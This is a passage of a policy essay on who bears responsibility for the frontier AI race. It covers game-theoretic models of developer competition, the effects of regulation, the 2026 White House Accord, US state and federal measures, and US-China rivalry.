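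According to Axios, OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, and signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Employees risk little by signing with their employer's approval. But they may have more power than they used in the letter. OpenAI's staff helped get Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a similar threat to stop work on a dangerous model would be hard to ignore. The signatories made no such threat, though a person who believes that nobody else can restrain the company might have reason to.

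Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", went further by calling on the industry to slow down. His offer to admit outside evaluators, which Altman matched, fits the trust calculation, because a company loses little by granting access even if its rival does not reciprocate. The other leaders gave up even less by agreeing with his general aim. InfoCom reports that by the end of November, OpenAI was still describing its September pause as a choice it had made without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards. After ten weeks of public agreement, the companies evidently had no way to check.

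Critics see this as a cartel, or as a way to protect the companies already in front. The 2019 paper helps show which part of their complaint is reasonable. Askell and colleagues wanted companies to agree on minimum safety work while still competing over research, and warned that even joint research must comply with competition law. Pacing goes further, because it is an agreement about the speed of research itself. Competitors who agree to slow down also agree, in effect, to spend less on outdoing one another, and customers may lose by it. The agreement can still be justified if the danger is real, but the risk to customers is a good reason for a public authority to approve and supervise it.

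Whether a rule protects the leaders also depends on whom it binds first. OpenAI's capability thresholds would apply to the most advanced developers first, so they would be a poor way to suppress small competitors, although those competitors might later find the safety requirements too expensive to meet. A ban on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, binds only the developers that are behind. Amodei has asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Willison reports this and also that Anthropic did not sign a letter, earlier in July, supporting models that anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on such models and that it fears cyberattacks, biological weapons and authoritarian governments. Those are serious concerns, but critics can fairly give more weight to a company's request for limits on itself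 than to its request for limits on the developers behind it.

### Can talk of a race help to create one?

People worried about the language of an AI race before most of the present competition existed. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat the story of a race as a danger separate from an actual race, which might lead developers to cut corners. They do not claim that the story is baseless. Research groups were already competing for a small number of talented people, and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

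The trust calculation shows how words could turn a possible race into a real one. Suppose A and B will each take care if they are at least 50 per cent sure that the other will, and each is 60 per cent sure. Both take care. Then politicians and executives spend a year saying that the other side will never slow down, and confidence falls to 40 per cent. Both now hurry, although nothing else has changed, and each can point to the other's conduct as proof that the speeches were right. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference because both companies would hurry anyway. People who believe that the race is inescapable therefore have little reason to be careful about what they say, but if they are wrong, their words may do a lot of harm.

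Askell and colleagues advised against needlessly adversarial talk in case it became self-fulfilling, and warned that even treating companies as if they cared only about profit could help make that true. Hostile language can also increase enmity, which makes the leader less careful in the 2013 model. A runner-up that hears "whoever wins AI wins" has reason to think losing would be terrible.

Comparisons with older contests can also mislead. *Against the new space race* objects that comparing AI to the space race makes it look like a contest in which one country's gain must be another's loss, and so encourages governments to regulate less. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people say they are racing and act as if they were, but argues that going fast is not clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds. The same would be true of A and B if a disaster harmed them enough.

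Developers have begun to choose their words more carefully. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman wrote in their November post that they wanted many companies to succeed, rather than "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". But some talk of restraint still spreads distrust. A company that says it is too risky for anyone to slow down alone is asking for cooperation while telling its rivals not to expect any from it. It would do better to add what it would do if they slowed down. Nobody has measured how much such talk contributed to the real race, and in December 2022 Google was responding to a product with a million users rather than to talk of this kind.

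### Is describing the trap a defence?

In his January essay, Amodei describes a trap in which so much money is at stake in AI that people find it hard to restrain the technology. Quartz reads the essay partly as a positioning statement, since Amodei runs one of the companies in the trap. That does not make his description false, but even an accurate description does not show that Anthropic is caught, because a company can understand a trap and still be free to leave it or to stop making it worse.

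To show that it is caught in the race, a developer would need evidence that restraint would set it back a long way and achieve little. The 2019 paper doesn't provide that evidence. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better than the first, and they present their analysis as a study of pessimistic cases rather than a prediction. OpenAI stayed near the front despite its short pauses in 2026. A longer pause might make it fall behind, so the defence becomes more plausible as critics demand more restraint, but it cannot justify refusing precautions that would barely set a developer back.

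The developers also entered the race knowingly. Many legal systems deny the defence of duress to someone who joined a violent gang when he could have foreseen that its members would threaten him. OpenAI warned of a competitive race in its charter, and Anthropic's founders were working there at the time. Both companies can reply that, unlike the gang member, they joined to protect other people. That is a better defence than having had no choice, but it depends on whether their conduct has made the race safer.

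Developers that foresaw the danger can't claim it surprised them. If blame depends on the harm a person should have expected, a developer that published an account of how competition erodes safety is more to blame for cutting corners than one that could not have known. A company that kept quiet about the danger should be judged by what it ought to have known, like a doctor who didn't check a patient's blood pressure. Otherwise, it would look more innocent than a company that was honest. Any developer could have read OpenAI's analysis since 2019, so those that said nothing can't use ignorance as an excuse.

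Developers have a duty to seek common rules because they foresaw the race, joined it and can offer terms to the other competitors. Foresight alone would not create this duty. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also foresaw the danger, but they had no company to slow down. The duty requires more than agreeing that somebody should write rules. A News quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This sounds stricter than any of OpenAI's earlier promises because it does not depend on what rivals do, but it includes no test for when control is at risk, so competitors cannot tell when OpenAI would stop. A developer that took its own account of the race seriously would publish such a test, say which actions by a rival it would match, and let someone outside the company decide whether the conditions had been met.

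## What do governments answer for when they leave the race unregulated?

A developer can offer its rivals terms but can't make them accept. A government can bind every developer within its borders at once, as the fine did in the invented race between A and B. Young treats power as a ground of responsibility, and on that view governments have a duty that no company has. That duty falls most heavily on the US government, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American.

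How much blame a government deserves for neglecting that duty depends on what a rule would have achieved and what the government did instead.

### Inaction, encouragement and obstruction

A government can leave companies to race, urge them on, or stop other authorities from restraining them. People tend to call all three a failure to regulate, although each affects the companies differently.

A government that encourages speed can create a dilemma between companies that might otherwise have trusted each other, whereas one that does nothing leaves an existing dilemma in place. In the version of the race where trust matters, A should take care if it is more than 50 per cent sure that B will. Inaction leaves that threshold unchanged. If the government gives a bonus worth 5 to any developer that hurries, A needs to be 75 per cent sure of B. With a bonus of 10, A gains nothing by taking care,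 however much it trusts B.

Congress has mostly been inactive. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced AI models. Any one senator can block such a request, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul did (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). By the end of the month, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Another Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, though the Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

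Paul's objection alone was enough to close the shortcut, so he can't say, as a legislator often can about a single vote, that it changed nothing, though another senator might have objected if he hadn't. Kennedy's bill could still have gone to an ordinary vote, but congressional leaders largely decide which bills get one. That is why Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing those leaders over the two senators' AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The leaders therefore answer for more of the inaction than other members do.

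The White House has gone further and encouraged the race. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lists among Trump's achievements that he eliminated the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", and adds that his 2025 action plan called for removing onerous regulations. In February, his adviser Michael Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

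A government can support AI without rewarding carelessness. It could, for example, help companies build data centres and still require safety tests. Its help rewards hurrying when it removes rules and presents their removal as part of that help.

Some federal politicians in the US have also tried to block other authorities' rules. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court and make some federal funding depend on whether states comply. He exempted some kinds of law, including those on child safety. The American delegation in India argued for "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,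 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Obstruction is the hardest of these to excuse. A bystander who swims badly may have an excuse for not going in after a drowning man, but not for holding back the lifeguard. Obstruction also counts as a cause even on Miller's narrow view, under which a cause must be something unusual or deliberate. Mere inaction may not count.

The administration defends its order against state laws by arguing that fifty different laws would be inconsistent and expensive to obey. That is a good reason to replace state laws with a national one, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for such a law. But the order came first and didn't depend on Congress passing anything. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a binding law. The order had less effect than intended because the states kept legislating.

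### What a common rule could achieve

The value of a common rule depends on how fast companies would go without one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how fast three competing companies would go with and without such a rule.

Each company uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research to make AI more capable. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger rises with the AI's capability and with how fast it is advancing, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A disaster at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is no disaster, one company wins a commercial prize. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival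 by 2.5.

Under the common rule, all three companies spend the same share of their computing on capability research, the share that is best for them jointly.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

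The companies themselves would gain from this rule. Gan leaves out the losses a disaster would cause to everyone else, which would strengthen the case for slowing down, and what customers lose by waiting, which would weaken it.

To see why companies go so much faster without a rule, suppose that one of them considers taking an extra month. The delay postpones its profits, which costs it 0.25 per cent of their value. If a rule makes all three wait, that is the only cost, because nobody gains on anybody else. Waiting is then worthwhile if the month cuts the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 per cent. A company in a race requires a cut of about 8.3 per cent. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a contest sensitivity κ (how much an earlier finish improves the odds) and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the cut it requires is

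Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In Gan's example this is 3 × 0.25 per cent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent. The first term is three times the discount rate because of an externality. A disaster would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own loss, so a month's delay has to do three times as much good before one company will accept it. The second term comes from the contest, because a company that waits alone improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize.

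Governments need to separate the harm companies do to others from the race between them, because the two problems call for different remedies. Liability law makes a company take that harm into account, but it does not end the race.

| What is taken away | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| Only the externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Only the contest | 0.33% | 12% |
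| Both, through a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Based on this table, a perfect system of liability between the companies would more than halve the risk but leave it more than five times as high as under a common rule. Liability to the public could reduce the risk further, but only if there were still a court to sue in and a company able to pay.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the externality. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39 per cent. The two reinforce each other, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds will take more risks for any private reward, including the prize.

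A company that limits itself achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one company alone keeps to the 0.06 per cent limit, its rivals cut their own research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from binding all three.

A mild rule that halved capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent of computing, would lengthen the dangerous period only from 18 to about 22 months. Gan assumes that each company's computing doubles every six months, so a slower company has more computing when it reaches each later stage. A government that wanted several extra years would have to stop almost all capability research, and few governments would try. The rule that adds at most a year is easier to imagine, and it would still lower the risk by 28 points.

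None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing into capability research, then chooses a contest strong enough to make them do so, so the contest's large role is partly a result of these assumptions. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal, falls from 65 per cent to 44 per cent.

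The model fails if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, because no contest, weak or strong, then makes companies settle on 50 per cent. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, and the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys are about AI in general rather than a sudden acceleration, so they don't show that the model is wrong. Even where the model fails, companies may not take care. With the contest at its original strength and a dangerous period of 9 or 12 months, they race at the fastest rate the model allows.

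The model's results also depend on safety research being productive. If the research taught nobody anything, delay would only expose people to danger for longer, so the companies would not slow down and a common rule would not make them. The model therefore gives good reason to think that a rule would be worth far more than one company's restraint, as long as time makes AI safer, but it is weak evidence of how much either would achieve.

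### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text fits on one page and that the president called the approach "self-policing".

Each company promises four layers of protection:

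- It will monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the results.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. The Accord also has no penalties, although the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

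In Gan's model the Accord does not slow the race, because each company can still choose its speed and gains as much as before by going faster. It could, however, make the race safer. If the audits led every company to spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety, five times as much as before, the companies would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

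This result follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits affect only safety work. A real auditor might find a fault that takes months to repair, in which case the model would understate the Accord's effect. But a company that went ahead anyway would face no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On that reading, the same ceremony produced some protection and encouraged the companies to keep up their speed.

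### When a rule would do harm

Regulation can also make things worse. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) uses a model to show when this can happen.

In one model of an AI race, two developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. A developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. In each round, a regulator may also catch the unsafe developer, which then loses that round's earnings. The researchers simulated 100 developers who tended to copy more successful competitors.

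Suppose first that the prize is close. If both developers take care, they split it. If both cut corners, they split it s times as soon, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Taking care is therefore better for the two of them together when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Care doesn't spread by itself at that level of risk, because a careful developer wins nothing against a reckless one. Against one opponent of each kind, a careful developer collects half a prize in total, while a reckless one collects one and a half, sooner but at the risk p. Care spreads only when

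p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers together | What they do without a regulator | Effect of punishing unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Speed | Cut corners | Suppresses useful speed |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Cut corners | Helps |
| Above 78% | Care | Take care | None |

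Punishment helps only in the middle range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. It gets wider as more developers join the race.

The results change if the prize is so distant that companies depend mainly on what they earn along the way. They then tend to take care, because a setback would cost them a round's earnings. When the risk of a setback is low, they are too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would leave them better off. When the risk is high, a moderate amount of monitoring works best.

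A government also has to match the penalty to the race. In one simulation, the prize is 10,000 for a race of 100 steps, or 100 a step, while each round's market is worth only 4. Losing one round's earnings hardly matters to a developer that is about to win. In a short race, the results stay the same even if a developer caught by the regulator loses its earnings in every later round. A useful penalty would have to put the prize at risk, for example by forbidding the developer to release the winning model.

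The warning about harmful regulation applies less to dangerous AI than it first appears, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. Even when their model lets a disaster spread, it reaches only others in the race. At a 10 per cent risk, developers do better by cutting corners. But if outsiders' losses from a disaster would be more than about 2.3 times the value of the prize, society as a whole does better when everyone takes care. A disaster that killed many people would easily exceed that threshold.

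Regulation may still be needed when the risk is very high. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent should have learned to take care, but they were no more careful than those who faced 60 per cent with the same advantage in speed. The simulated developers become careful by copying those who do well, but the AI industry may not get many chances to learn from a catastrophe.

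A government could still use this model to defend doing nothing if it had good reason to think the risk was low. Trump seems to think it is low. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he sincerely believes that and is wrong, his mistake is about the facts. But the people who build the technology disagree with him, so he needs better evidence than a suspicion of their motives.

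### What the rules in force cover

The main measures at the end of 2026 deal with safety or disclosure, and none of them limits the speed of development.

| Measure | What it does | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, December 2025 | Directs agencies to challenge state AI laws | Other authorities' rules |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release | Disclosure to government, voluntary |
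| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company controls and outside audits | Safety, voluntary |
| California transparency law, in force since January 2026 | Makes developers publish safety test results and protects whistleblowers | Disclosure |
| California audit laws, signed September 2026 | Set up a framework for independent audits | Safety |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Imposes safety and reporting duties on developers of large models | Safety and disclosure |
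| EU AI Act, with powers to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Safety and disclosure |

The order of June 2026 could delay a release by a month if a company chose to take part, but the company could keep training its next model during that time. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more, and can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. By Han and colleagues' reasoning, a company close to a very large prize might accept a 3 per cent fine and carry on, though losing its European customers would harm it more. But the Commission can't tell an American company how fast to do research in California, so it answers for less of the race than the US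 government does.

State laws reach beyond state borders, because AI developers that operate in California or New York have to obey those states' laws no matter where their competitors are. A state could in principle limit how fast every such company develops AI. None has done so, and the federal government would probably challenge a state that did.

Bills in Congress come closer to regulating the pace of development. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Companies could race freely until the danger was imminent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, which would stop the race at that point but wouldn't slow companies before they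 reached it.

The government has also made rules that outsiders can't read. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the result. A common rule works partly by assuring each competitor that the others are under the same limit, and a company that can't read the rule doesn't get that assurance. Secrecy may still be sensible for the details of a test that a company could otherwise train its model to pass.

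### Did regulators know too little?

Paul objected to the kill-switch bill because he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also said that Congress can't rush AI legislation. These objections are fair when a bill is loosely drafted, but weaker against one like the Frontier Act, which bases its audits on a company's revenue and resources and so would mainly affect the few leading developers.

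Han and colleagues mention the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't easily predict what a technology will do until it is well developed and widely used, and by then it is hard to control. A legislature that waits until it fully understands AI may therefore act too late to make a useful rule. Lack of understanding is a reason to start with laws that gather information, such as duties to report incidents and admit inspectors. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected it as a further delay, which was a reasonable objection nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

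The executive branch has less excuse than Congress. Biden's order of October 2023 provided for developers to test powerful models and share the results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the executive branch can't use its lack of that information as much of an excuse. Officials have since built up other sources, and by June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all agreed to let a federal centre review their models. That same month, the Commerce Department required export licences for certain Anthropic models. Whether or not that decision was right, officials evidently thought they knew enough about those models to restrict them.

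### Companies that fought the rules

Companies that lobbied against state AI laws share responsibility for governments' failure to regulate. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to safety-test the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it guarded support after winning changes. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that federal law should override pending state AI laws. Meta, Google, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also pressed for national rules that would limit state regulation, especially in California.

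Companies have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025, technology firms and their backers promised up to $200 million to two super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The groups, one of which Meta funds, criticise politicians they think give AI too little support. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour regulation, so not all of the industry has lobbied against rules.

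A company that helped to defeat a rule shares responsibility for its absence. Its best excuse for hurrying is that nothing restrains its rivals, and that excuse is much weaker if the company paid to keep them unrestrained. The charge is less serious if the company wants a strong national law in place of weaker state laws, since it may be trying to improve regulation. It is more serious if the company wants the state laws gone whether or not Congress replaces them, because it is then trying to avoid regulation.

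None of this reduces the politicians' responsibility. In American tort law, a wrongdoer is no less liable because somebody else also caused the injury, and the same seems right for a legislator who gives in to a lobbyist. The Senate's 99–1 vote shows that politicians could resist lobbying. Newsom signed laws on independent audits two years after his veto. In September 2026 Trump rejected regulation when several of the industry's leaders were asking for it, so he can't blame that decision on pressure from them.

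### Does asking for rules pass on the duty?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a proposal on 2 June 2026 for a federal framework to govern the most capable AI, in the same week that Altman met leaders in Congress. A company that has asked for rules may feel that it has done its part and that the rest is up to the government.

Hawley complained of "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He thinks companies should pay for the damage done by AI agents they design recklessly, and he objects to letting companies write their own rules or escape competition law.

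He is right to insist on liability, since asking for regulation doesn't make a careless design any safer. His refusal to relax competition law is harder to judge. It would protect customers from a cartel, but if Congress also fails to pass a common rule, companies that want to slow down together may have no lawful way to do it. The government would then be blocking their solution while failing to provide one. Liability would still help, but in Gan's model it doesn't end the contest. It would be better to permit agreements on safety and the pace of research, under public supervision, while still forbidding agreements on prices.

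Trump responded to the companies with suspicion, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The request is unusual. It could mean that the danger is serious, or that the companies expect a milder law that would suit them. Officials could find out which by drafting a rule with real limits and seeing who still supported it.

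The companies' request adds to the government's responsibility. Legislators could once say that strict rules would wreck an unwilling industry, but that excuse is weaker now that the leading companies have asked for binding rules. This need not reduce the companies' own responsibility. In Gan's example, a common rule, which only the government can impose, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 points, but a company that slows down alone while waiting for Congress still lowers it by 18.

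## When states race each other, which of them must move first?

The US government can impose the same limit on Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody can impose one on the United States and China. A government is like the regulator in the invented race between A and B when it deals with its own companies, but like A when it deals with a rival country. A rule that delayed every American company by a month would leave their order unchanged but would use up about 15 per cent of the country's six-and-a-half-month lead over China.

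These roles conflict only when a rule slows development. Requiring companies to report accidents would take them little time, and requiring them to guard their models better would help the United States stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale on which most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Only a company at level 5 could stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Competition with China is therefore a reason to adopt a security rule, because a rival that can steal the best American model doesn't need to overtake it.

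A government can also slow its rival. Washington's restrictions on exports of advanced chips affect how fast Chinese developers work, and Washington could relax them to reward China for holding back. This power adds to the government's responsibility because no company has it.

### How each side describes the other

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan's main goal is "dominance in this global race", according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay on the legal website Lawfare. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. In this account, China is the follower, and the United States cannot take more care because China is chasing it.

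Americans also object to how China follows. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own on the answers. If so, the companies behaved dishonestly, but that is a better reason for Americans to protect their models than to build new ones faster, since rivals could copy those too.

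China presents itself as the side that wants to cooperate. It called its new AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But in November its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

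Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. This is consistent with China being willing to share, but giving a model away can also be a way to compete, as Altman recognised in 2022 when he proposed an open model to discourage rivals. It also creates a safety risk, because a developer that later finds a dangerous flaw can't recall the copies.

### Is there really a race between the states?

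Arbel and Tokson think the word "race" is misleading. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, but AI has none, because rivals soon learn what the leader has done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek also built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama model, and Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

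Some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than a research idea. They also doubt that self-improving AI could give one country a permanent lead, because improvements usually become harder to find, which would let a follower catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. This is a reasonable prediction, but it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

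Even if they are right, states can race without a finish line. A few months' lead in breaking into other countries' computers could be valuable even if it didn't last, and a state could gain it by taking less care. Their argument is more convincing as a claim that the prize is smaller than politicians think, which would justify accepting less danger to win it.

It is also unclear whether China's government is racing to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many of the best models were free to download. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, later concluded that Americans had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.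 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which quotes him, adds that the US has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government set on winning the race would probably have blocked those sales.

Some evidence points the other way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while the country develops its own chips (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). But a country might favor its own chips just to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

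The US government says it is racing, and Chinese companies are competing hard. It is uncertain whether Beijing wants to reach superintelligence first, and a secret programme would leave little public evidence. A government that accepts danger because it believes China is racing should therefore show why it believes this, especially since its own hurry could cause China to race.

### Why racing may be bad even for the winner

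Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
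|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the best choice regardless of what the rival does. But on these figures racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance the rival will race. The table is therefore not enough to support their case.

Their case also depends on the claim that if one state holds back, its rival becomes more likely to do the same. Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that China would hold back if the United States did, but only a 20 per cent chance if the United States raced. Holding back would then be worth 2.4 to the United States and racing 1.4. If the chance were 50 per cent whatever the United States did, holding back would be worth 1.5 and racing 2. The dispute is thus largely about how much influence each country has over the other, which can't be worked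 out from the payoffs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, racing could be a mistake even against a state that was certain to race. They leave that question open.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, co-written by Matthew Rendall, names three dangers for a state that races: it might lose, it might provoke a war, or people might lose control of AI. A state that expects its rival to soon dominate it has a reason to attack first. AI might also help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, which deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to destroy. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even from superintelligence. But the fear of losing them might be enough to make leaders quicker to launch in a crisis.

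Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaces it. Even if alignment were solved, a government could use an AI that perfectly obeyed it to dominate others, and laws and treaties to prevent this take time to negotiate.

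A third option is for each state to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025. It is attractive because it doesn't require trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time but would not last, because developers will eventually need less computing power, leaving fewer large data centres to attack. If companies also learned to block cyberattacks, states could threaten only a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country.

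### Could a careful leader make the race safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best argument for staying ahead in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could give up part of it to work on alignment when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

The 2013 race model supports part of this, because the leader's safety in that model equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. Chip controls have an advantage over racing because they can lengthen the American lead without speeding up American development.

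But chip controls may also make China more hostile. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If the controls double both the lead and enmity, to 0.4 and 1, the safety level and the risk stay the same. Nobody has measured how much the real controls have changed either the lead or enmity, but China's threat to retaliate suggests that they have had some effect on enmity.

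A lead also makes people safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and his co-authors object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would want to do this, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that China would wait peacefully while its rival built something that could overpower it, and warn that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

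The idea that a more careful state should lead can withstand these objections, but only if the state is in fact careful. It can show that only through what it requires of its own developers. A government that cites China as a reason to avoid such requirements therefore weakens its best argument for staying ahead of China.

### Two treaties with unequal duties

The 1992 climate convention is a precedent for asking leaders to act first. It gave all states "common but differentiated responsibilities", but developed countries were to take the lead because they had produced most past emissions and could best afford to cut them. These countries were to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, and the richest were also to help poorer countries with money and technology.

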